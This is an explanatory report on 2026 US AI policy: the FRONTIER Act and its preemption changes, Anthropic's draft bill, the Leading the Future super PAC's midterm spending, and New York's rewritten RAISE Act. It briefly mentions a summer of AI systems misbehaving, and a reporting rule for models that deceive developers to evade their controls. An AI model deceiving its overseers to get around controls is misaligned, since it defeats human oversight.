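In late May 2026, the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. The aides spent three days on tours, dinners and briefings with executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the group included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip, Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who lead the House Democrats' AI task force. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft four days after the aides returned.

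The trip probably had less influence on the draft than the timing suggests. The draft ran to 269 pages, and its sponsors must have settled most of it before the aides left for Austin. It also made audits mandatory, whereas Shaw describes ITI and its members as lobbying for voluntary standards and limits on developers' liability. If the hosts meant the trip to shape the draft, they got only part of what they wanted.

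The trip could have mattered more for the next version of the bill, which the House sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee's subcommittee counsels had been in Austin, and aides like them advise members on which bills to advance and which amendments to accept. The companies had three days to explain their problems to these aides, in pleasant surroundings and with few critics present. Such access rarely leaves evidence of a changed vote, so its effect is easy to exaggerate or miss.

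### From a ceiling to a floor

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the ban on state laws about AI development in general. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models: transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate the companies that deploy AI and set rules for their own purchases.

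The federal duties would increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would have to keep a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could temporarily suspend a model.

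The narrower preemption clause won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In a statement her office published, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy called seven weeks from draft to bill "astounding" for Congress. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more critical. CCIA was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

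The July bill would have blocked a state requirement for yearly audits of frontier models, like the one in SB 1047. It might not have blocked SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because such a ban is not obviously a rule about transparency, audits or reporting. The bill therefore left states some room to act on the most serious dangers, though courts would have had to decide how much.

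On November 19, after an election that gave Democrats control of the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that replaced this clause with "floor preemption". Under floor preemption, the federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves in force those that protect people more. If California required incident reports sooner than the federal law did, developers would have to meet California's deadline, whereas under July's version only the federal deadline would have applied. Someone will still have to decide which law is "more protective" when a state is stricter on one point and looser on another.

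Several pressures pushed Trahan in this direction. She had faced criticism at home over preemption since before the June draft, and the new House majority made Republican votes less important. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) also describes a summer in which AI systems misbehaved and employees of AI companies warned of disaster, after which stronger state laws looked imminent. By November, a ceiling on state laws that had seemed a fair trade in June would have blocked rules that many Democrats wanted.

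The change left the bill without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking. He had cosponsored the July version, which his office promoted as part of a national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A floor gives up the uniformity that made such a framework attractive to many Republicans and to the industry.

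### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Its preemption clause resembled the one in the July FRONTIER Act and left child safety laws in place. But Hashim, who favors strong regulation, reports that the draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act had left them room to do.

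The federal rules the draft offered in exchange were weaker. Outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from releasing the model. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

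Anthropic's support for preemption was consistent with its opposition to the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules. The company had said it preferred a federal law even when it endorsed SB 53. It is harder to explain why the rules it proposed were weak. The entrenchment claim offers one explanation, since Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year and it had far more to lose if a model was blocked. Hashim offers another, that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company and made it defensive. Fear of arbitrary officials would explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to approve any order, but not why it would let evaluators certify themselves.

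After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

### The law in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois keep their frontier safety laws, Connecticut has SB 5, and Colorado has the weaker law that replaced its AI Act. The executive order remains in effect, so states with AI laws still risk lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money.

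In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in committee. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it or introduce a successor.

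The bills lawmakers are likely to start from have moved away from the industry's position. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals on frontier AI, including Trahan's revision, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Two of the three have no Republican sponsor, and any bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

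If Congress passes a law that sets only minimum standards, companies would have to follow it as well as any stricter state laws, which is nearly the reverse of what they sought in 2025. Some companies that have spent two years calling for a national standard may now decide they are better off without one.

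## Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

On August 15, 2025, six weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, some of the AI industry's richest investors and executives registered a super PAC called Leading the Future. Lobbying had failed to persuade Congress to preempt state AI laws, so they sought to influence the makeup of the next Congress. The super PAC announced more than $100 million in initial funding and seemed likely to dominate the midterms. By November 2026, its donations had nearly stopped, and it lost the competitive general election race on which it had spent the most.

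### The Fairshake model

The founders borrowed their plan from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC network is Fairshake. Under this plan, as Sledge (2026) describes it in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an industry builds a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who want strict regulation, and gives generously to allies and possible allies in both parties.

Crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on 67 House and Senate seats in 2024, according to White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. White runs Tech Influence Watch, which tracks election spending by the crypto and AI industries, and is critical of both. The largest sum, $40.1 million, went into the Ohio Senate race to unseat the Democrat Sherrod Brown. The super PACs also spent about $10 million each to help two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats. After Brown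 lost, Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (quoted in White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

The boast was part of the strategy, because a fund that politicians fear may not need to spend against most of them. The well-publicized defeat of one candidate it opposes can therefore help it more than a dozen wins that get little attention.

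The ads seldom mention the industry that pays for them. Few people choose a member of Congress based on their views on crypto or AI, so the ads focus on whatever might persuade voters in the district. Politicians can still find out who paid. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad never explicitly mentioned AI, though it praised Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". One arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 airing it, and Gober won the nomination. Because the ads focus on other issues, a victory is not evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

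### The network and its donors

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, argue that the United States needs rapid AI development to compete with China and protect its economy. At its launch, the group said it would oppose candidates it saw as slowing AI down, according to The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025). In practice, these included candidates who wanted safety rules. The group spent the most to defeat Alex Bores of New York, who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety rules rather than slowing AI development.

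The main super PAC buys few ads itself and mostly passes money to American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. This lets a Democratic candidate accept help from a group that has never backed a Republican, although the same people fund both groups. An offshoot, American Mission Florida, supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. Another affiliate, Building the Future, campaigns for data centers. The network also has a dark money group, Build American AI, which runs ads and pays social media influencers to promote the American AI industry.

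The plan to help both parties irritated the White House, NBC News reported in October 2025. By the following spring, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was backing a rival nonprofit, Innovation Council Action. The group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

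Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the super PAC's filing for 2025, lists few donors. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million in August. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, which brought the total to $50.1 million. In the first quarter of 2026, the super PAC raised another $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

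These filings list a gift from the firm and then attribute the same money to its two founders, so they are easy to misread. Campaign Legal Center (2026) puts the donors' total at over $125 million in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), apparently by counting the firm's $50 million twice. The correct total is about $75 million.

Two other well-known backers are hard or impossible to find in the main super PAC's reports. Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of Palantir, appears to have given $250,000 directly to American Mission through a company he controls. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) also lists Ron Conway, the investor who apparently lobbied against SB 1047, as an early backer. But the 2025 filing doesn't list him, so his money probably went to an affiliate.

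Perplexity was the only AI company that contributed to the first $75 million, giving $100,000, or about 0.1 percent. Two thirds came from a venture capital firm and one third from a married couple. These donors had more of a financial interest in share values than in current revenue. OpenAI does not appear in the filings, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future.

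### Meta's separate super PACs

Meta built its own political operation instead of joining Leading the Future. It focused on state elections because state legislatures were writing most of the AI laws. It has a $20 million committee for California and a second super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states.

State legislative races usually cost far less than races for Congress, so $20 million can be spread across many more races. Meta also keeps control of the money, whereas in a joint fund it would have to share that control. As with Meta's lobbying, some of this money may be aimed at child safety bills rather than AI. The totals that journalists compiled for the federal midterms exclude spending on state races, so they understate how much the industry spent on elections.

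### What the network raised and what it spent

Estimates of the network's size range from $28 million to $140 million, mostly because they measure different things.

| Amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | August 2025 | Initial funding the network announced, including pledges |
| $50.1 million | December 2025 | Donations the main super PAC had received |
| Over $140 million | April 2026 | The network's own total, including affiliates |
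| Over $75 million | June 2026 | Donations the main super PAC had received |
| $28.4 million | October 2026 | Spending by the super PAC and its affiliates |
| $72.3 million or $79 million | November 2026 | Federal spending by all AI super PACs, on both sides |

The first $100 million must have included pledges, because only half had arrived by the end of the year. The network had said the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, and Andreessen Horowitz eventually gave $50 million, so these two sources could account for the full $100 million. The Brockmans never gave their second $25 million, however.

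The $140 million figure is harder to check. If it included the Brockmans' missing gift, the main super PAC accounts for about $100 million, and the other $40 million would have to be money that affiliates had raised or expected to raise. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that $40 million existed, because Build American AI keeps its donors secret. But an announcement can worry legislators even if some of the money never arrives.

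Filings show that the main super PAC gave its two arms $5 million each in 2025 and another $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026. It also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida that quarter. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the super PAC gave each arm a further $10 million in the second quarter and ended June with $31.5 million. It had started that quarter with about $51 million, so donations must have nearly stopped during those three months, well before anyone reported that the network was in trouble.

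The two arms had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), which used a tally by the nonprofit OpenSecrets. With roughly $10 million more in the general election, the network probably spent a little over $30 million on federal candidates, less than half of what its main super PAC raised. Some of the rest went to state politics and running costs, and just over $20 million was unspent after the election.

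Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) reported that the news site Transformer counted $72.3 million, of which nearly $28 million came from groups that wanted fewer AI regulations. The $28 million looks slightly low, since Hashim and Irwin, who write for Transformer, had already attributed $28.4 million to Leading the Future and its affiliates in mid-October. Even with a few million more, groups fighting regulation would account for less than half of AI super PAC spending. Most of the rest came from groups that wanted stronger safeguards, chiefly Public First, a network that Anthropic helps fund.

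Headlines about $79 million of "AI industry" money therefore mislead readers who take it to mean money against regulation. By the summer, the safety groups had raised much less than Leading the Future but had spent a larger share of their money.

White calculates that $50.2 million of AI super PAC spending benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. The difference reflects where the largest fight took place more than a preference for Democrats. The two networks spent over $20 million for and against Bores alone, all of it in a Democratic primary, and White's method counts an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats.

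### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as their donors. Campaign Legal Center alleged in May 2026 that American Mission and Think Big were evading this rule. Think Big had made almost 97% of its payments to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had made over 94% of its payments to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave the addresses of mail centers in Nevada. Neither had a website or appeared to have clients outside the network.

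On paper, American Mission paid Summit Ridge to produce and place television and digital ads, send text messages, give advice, run a website and cover banking fees. A company a few weeks old with no public presence is unlikely to have done all of this itself. The complaint argues that the two companies merely passed the money on and that the super PACs should have named the businesses that did the work. Together the companies had received over $10.5 million. By late October the total had passed $30 million, according to an Intercept investigation summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

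Campaigns often hire a media firm that pays others to film an ad or buy airtime, and they don't always have to list every subcontractor. The complaint therefore depends on showing that the Delaware companies were not independent businesses. The companies' shared registration date and lack of other customers support that argument but don't prove it.

This secrecy covers the recipients of the money, while the donors to the main super PAC remain public. Voters can still learn that Andreessen and Brockman paid for an ad, which limits the harm to them. But reporters cannot see, for example, whether the network hired a candidate's consultants, which could be a sign of illegal coordination.

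### Early success in the primaries

The network had its best results in the spring, when it claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. It had supported candidates of both parties there who opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. Moffatt told Fox News that this "recent success" had allowed the network to enter more races. In July, spokesperson Jesse Hunt told Axios that the network's resources would let it keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

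Primaries are a sensible place for such a fund to spend. Few people vote in them, many of the candidates are unknown, and voters cannot choose by party. In a district that always elects the same party, the winner of that party's primary is also nearly certain to reach Congress. A few hundred thousand dollars can make a candidate familiar to voters in such a primary, but would have little effect in a large Senate race.

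The two main AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Most of it went to competitive races, according to Sledge, but the fight over Bores accounts for much of that. Elsewhere, Leading the Future often backed candidates who were already ahead. Think Big, for example, spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts Democratic primary that he led by 15 to 20 points. The network could count such a race as a success, though Koh would probably have won without its help.

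Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Bores, more than a quarter of its total spending by mid-October. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. This was the network's only large attempt to punish an opponent, but the network did not celebrate his defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who opposed the network, told Axios that its silence showed that "they know they were not responsible for it". Another possible explanation is that the race had drawn a great deal of attention to Bores and AI regulation, which the network would not have wanted to prolong because it prefers not to talk about AI.

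### The general election

The network spent much less after the primaries. By October 26, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although its committees had reported $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs on either side had gone to contested general election races. WIRED's final tally put the network's general election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

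The exception was that state's Senate race. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican and the sister of the late senator Lindsey Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. The ads usually leave out the AI industry, which is one of the method's strengths, but Andrews made the omission a weakness by telling voters about the industry.

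| Race | Candidate the network supported | Its spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Conceded, trailing 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

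The results and most of the sums come from the Fortune article *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The figure for Buckhout comes from White and covers her primary, which she won with the network's help. In November, the Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC, spent $612,000 against her. Some of the money for Graham went to her primary runoff, so not all of it should count toward the $10 million. White's count for Graham on the morning after the election was lower, at nearly $4.1 million.

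The network won one of these four races, the one where it spent the least and backed its only Democrat. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but that overstates what the results can prove, because party explains them better than anyone's view of AI. Democrats took both the House and the Senate, and most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Public First itself spent $857,000 on Moskowitz's Republican opponent in Florida and $960,000 on a Republican in Alabama during his primary, and both men lost in November.

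Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative super PAC that also favors AI, supported Republicans in the Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. In Kansas it ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit", a rare departure from Fairshake's practice of running ads about other issues. The group spent just $81,000 there, far too little to test whether voters could be persuaded to like the industry.

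South Carolina is a slightly better test of whether the industry's money hurts a candidate, because Andrews made an issue of it. But Senate Leadership Fund, a much larger Republican super PAC, also spent $13 million to defeat her, and other Republicans without such a nickname also lost that night. Graham lost despite the money, but nobody can tell from one race whether it reduced Andrews's vote.

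### Why win rates prove little

After the election, the super PAC Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went toward candidates who lost.

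Winning 10 of 18 races is a success rate of 56%. Adding 74 near-certain victories raises it to 91%, even if the money in those 74 races changed nothing. A fund could raise the rate further by giving small sums to another hundred safe incumbents. These victories cost little, as crypto super PACs spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats in 2026.

Across both industries, safe bets made up 61% of the contests that super PACs entered but only 18% of their spending. Competitive races made up 26% of the contests and 72% of the spending. A success rate that counts every race equally therefore mostly reflects the safe bets, which mattered least.

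Counting dollars instead of races distorts the results in a different way. On the morning after the election, White reported that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Over $64 million of the losses came from the Ohio Senate race, where the crypto industry tried and failed to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Without Ohio, the two industries still lost eight of eleven races, but they had far more money on the winning side than on the losing side. Almost none of the Ohio money was related to AI, so it should not be used to judge Leading the Future's performance.

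Even a win rate limited to close races would not show how much the spending affected the results, because funds choose candidates who look strong, and those candidates' opponents may have rich backers too. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar candidates with and without the money, and one election has too few such candidates.

Spending on a safe seat can buy influence even if it doesn't change who wins. A member who faces no serious opponent may serve for decades and lead a committee, and will probably remember who helped. One of the network's late choices was Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The network spent $200,000 supporting him. Hashim and Irwin see this as evidence that the network had strayed from its mission. It may also have been an attempt to befriend a critic who was going to win anyway, in line with the Fairshake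 method.

The Ohio result did more damage to the other half of that method, making politicians afraid to oppose the industry. Brown's defeat in 2024 had been the crypto industry's proof that opposing it was dangerous, but two years later he beat the most expensive campaign it had ever run. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress rested on fear and should now shrink. Leading the Future never had an example as convincing as Brown's defeat, and that example is now much less convincing.

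### The donors pull back

The clearest sign of the network's decline came in October 2026, before the election, when its main super PAC reported receiving no new donations in the third quarter. Building the Future also reported that it had received none by September 30, although it spent $400,000 on Graham soon afterward.

The Brockmans' second $25 million was the largest missing gift. The network had told The New York Times in February that the money would arrive in the first quarter. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the couple had no plans to give more and that he felt "terrible" about the network becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". The Times published the message at the end of September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

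OpenAI's employees had pushed Brockman toward this decision. He described the first gift as personal, but employees saw it as the company's leaders trying to block AI regulation. Ten days before his Slack message, OpenAI said in a blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". In July, some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance.

Their protest is some evidence against the entrenchment claim. OpenAI pays many of its staff partly in shares, so they stand to gain from the company's growth as Brockman does, though on a smaller scale. Some of them still gave money to oppose a fund defending that growth. An AI company also needs skilled people who could easily find work elsewhere, which gives employees unusual power over their bosses' politics. Industries with more replaceable workers, such as tobacco, faced less of this pressure.

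In October, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that Conway, too, regretted giving money to the network. Conway is a major Democratic donor, and the network had made partisan moves that were likely to upset him. Fairshake had alienated some of its Democratic donors in the same way two years earlier. A fund that supports both parties can raise money from donors to both, but those donors then help pay for some candidates they want to lose.

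Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark was not a neutral assessment, because he had reason to distance himself from a fund that had embarrassed his company. But he heads a leading developer, and if he thinks political money has failed, he may be less likely to encourage others to provide it.

The network's low spending in the autumn has at least two possible explanations. Sledge reports that campaign finance experts saw it as a retreat from an angry public. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Alternatively, the network may have always planned to spend most of its money in primaries, where it goes further, and to keep a reserve for the next election. This is less likely because the network said in April that it would expand to more races in the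 coming months. The lack of donations is also hard to explain as strategy, since a group saving for 2028 would still accept them.

Hashim and Irwin blame several mistakes, including the network's failure to foresee how much its opponents would raise. Above all, they think it misjudged public opinion. The network had committed to overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard, which became very hard to defend after a summer of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Their publication favors AI safety and had reported critically on the network, but the network's weak fundraising supports their account.

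AI companies earned far more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, yet the industry's largest political fund raised nothing. This does not fit the simplest version of the entrenchment claim, in which political spending rises with revenue. The fund's donors still had money, but they had found that spending it could provoke their own employees, give opponents a slogan and bring in rival donors with AI fortunes of their own. The fund still has over $20 million, and Hashim and Irwin expect its remaining supporters to return in 2028 with a more partisan plan.

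## New York's RAISE Act and the AI money spent for and against its author

Alex Bores, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most to defeat, is a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state legislature passed the frontier AI bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers rewrote most of it. By the time of Bores's Democratic primary for Congress a year later, the law no longer contained the parts the industry disliked most. Super PACs concerned with AI still spent about $27 million on the primary, more than two thirds of it supporting Bores.

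### What the legislature passed

The RAISE Act applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the bill's text as published by AGORA, defines a frontier model by the same computing and cost thresholds as SB 1047. The definition also covers models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) if this costs the developer over $5 million. But a startup that had only distilled someone else's model would have had no duties unless it had spent over $100 million in total on such training.

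Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to put safeguards in place, publish a safety protocol and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It could not have deployed a model if that would have created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The harm would have had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million in penalties for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

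The RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models resembled the one in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier. The Act was otherwise less strict, with no requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, no outside audits and no whistleblower protections. (A comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lists audits and whistleblower protections among the original provisions, perhaps because an earlier draft contained them.) Like SB 1047, the Act set no limit on training.

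Bores said he wrote the bill because companies had not kept the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports his explanation and cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill.

### How Hochul rewrote it

New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can sign it on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes the next year. This gave the industry six months to lobby the governor for a veto or changes.

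Venture capital firms did much of the lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz also backed the American Innovators Network, a coalition of young startups and investors. Transformer found that the network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on online ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times.

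Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the network told legislators it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that these bills went much further. Few early-stage startups have spent $100 million on training, so the RAISE Act would have covered hardly any of the network's startup members. Andreessen Horowitz had more at stake, because it also invests in OpenAI.

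Alphabet and Meta also lobbied, concentrating their New York spending on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that the AI Alliance, an association whose members include universities, ran ads against the bill. The bill exempted universities' academic research, so this could be an example of opposition spreading beyond the companies it would regulate. But the member universities may not have known about the ads, and membership does not show that a university depends on AI.

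Both sides raised money for Hochul's reelection while the bill awaited her decision. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000, according to San Francisco Public Press. Ron Conway and the head of Tech:NYC, an industry group, later helped her raise money in San Francisco. Dayen reports in The American Prospect that some sources believed Hochul delayed her decision to get as much as possible from both sides. Because both sides raised money for her, the fundraisers alone cannot explain why she preferred the industry's version.

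On December 9, Hochul sent lawmakers a proposal that crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with text very close to California's SB 53. Lawmakers negotiated for ten days and recovered some of what they had lost, and Hochul signed the Act on December 19. She signed the agreed amendments in March 2026.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
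| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The revenue threshold exempts developers that spend heavily on training but sell little. Transformer's likely example is Safe Superintelligence, a startup run by OpenAI's former chief scientist. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that the original threshold would have covered more Chinese developers, whose revenue is generally lower.

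The final law also narrowed the definition of an incident. The original bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires them to report a theft only if it results in death or injury. San Francisco Public Press calls this a change from an early warning system to "post-disaster documentation". That is mostly right, but the text published by the New York State Senate keeps one early warning requirement. Developers must report when, outside of testing, a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

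In return, lawmakers got a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with it, name their main owners and help pay its costs. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, a power that California's law does not give its regulators. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the office has not yet used these powers.

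WSHU (2025) reported that lobbyists had asked Hochul to drop the ban on releasing dangerous models because they considered it vague. When she signed the Act, she made a similar complaint in a memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The phrase "unreasonable risk" does leave a judge much to interpret, but if vagueness had been the main problem, she could have asked for a clearer definition instead of deleting the ban.

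SB 53 made the rewrite much easier because it gave Hochul a finished text that the industry could accept and that a prominent Democratic governor had already signed. Wiener had written SB 53 after the defeat of SB 1047 in 2024, so the industry's victory in California also helped it in New York a year later. Copying California's law gave companies some of the uniformity they were seeking from Congress. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) praised the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

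Lawmakers could have refused to pass the amendments and let the original Act take effect, but that would have broken an agreement with a governor whose signature they needed for other bills. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the Act with Bores, told San Francisco Public Press that he could not change the minds of Hochul's staff about using California's approach and would try again later.

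### The campaign against Bores

In October 2025, Bores, who once worked for Palantir and has a master's degree in machine learning, entered the race to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler. Nadler's district, New York's 12th, lies in the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic.

Leading the Future released its first ad against Bores the same week as Hochul's proposal, more than six months before the primary. In the ad, the group warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* suggests that the group was also trying to influence Hochul. If so, the ad probably came too late to affect her proposal. Lawmakers still won concessions from her after it appeared.

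The ad departed from Fairshake's usual method by telling voters what the industry disliked about the candidate, which was a risk in a state where most people supported the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Michigan Public found that the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have made Bores better known. But many candidates start in single digits and gain support as voters learn their names, and millions of dollars in ads also supported Bores.

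Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores, and groups supporting him spent $19.26 million, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarizes a Verge report based on federal filings. The total of $27.4 million is higher than Sledge's $21.3 million because Sledge included only two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Subtracting Leading the Future's spending from Sledge's total leaves about $13.1 million for Public First, so other groups must have spent about $6.1 million supporting Bores.

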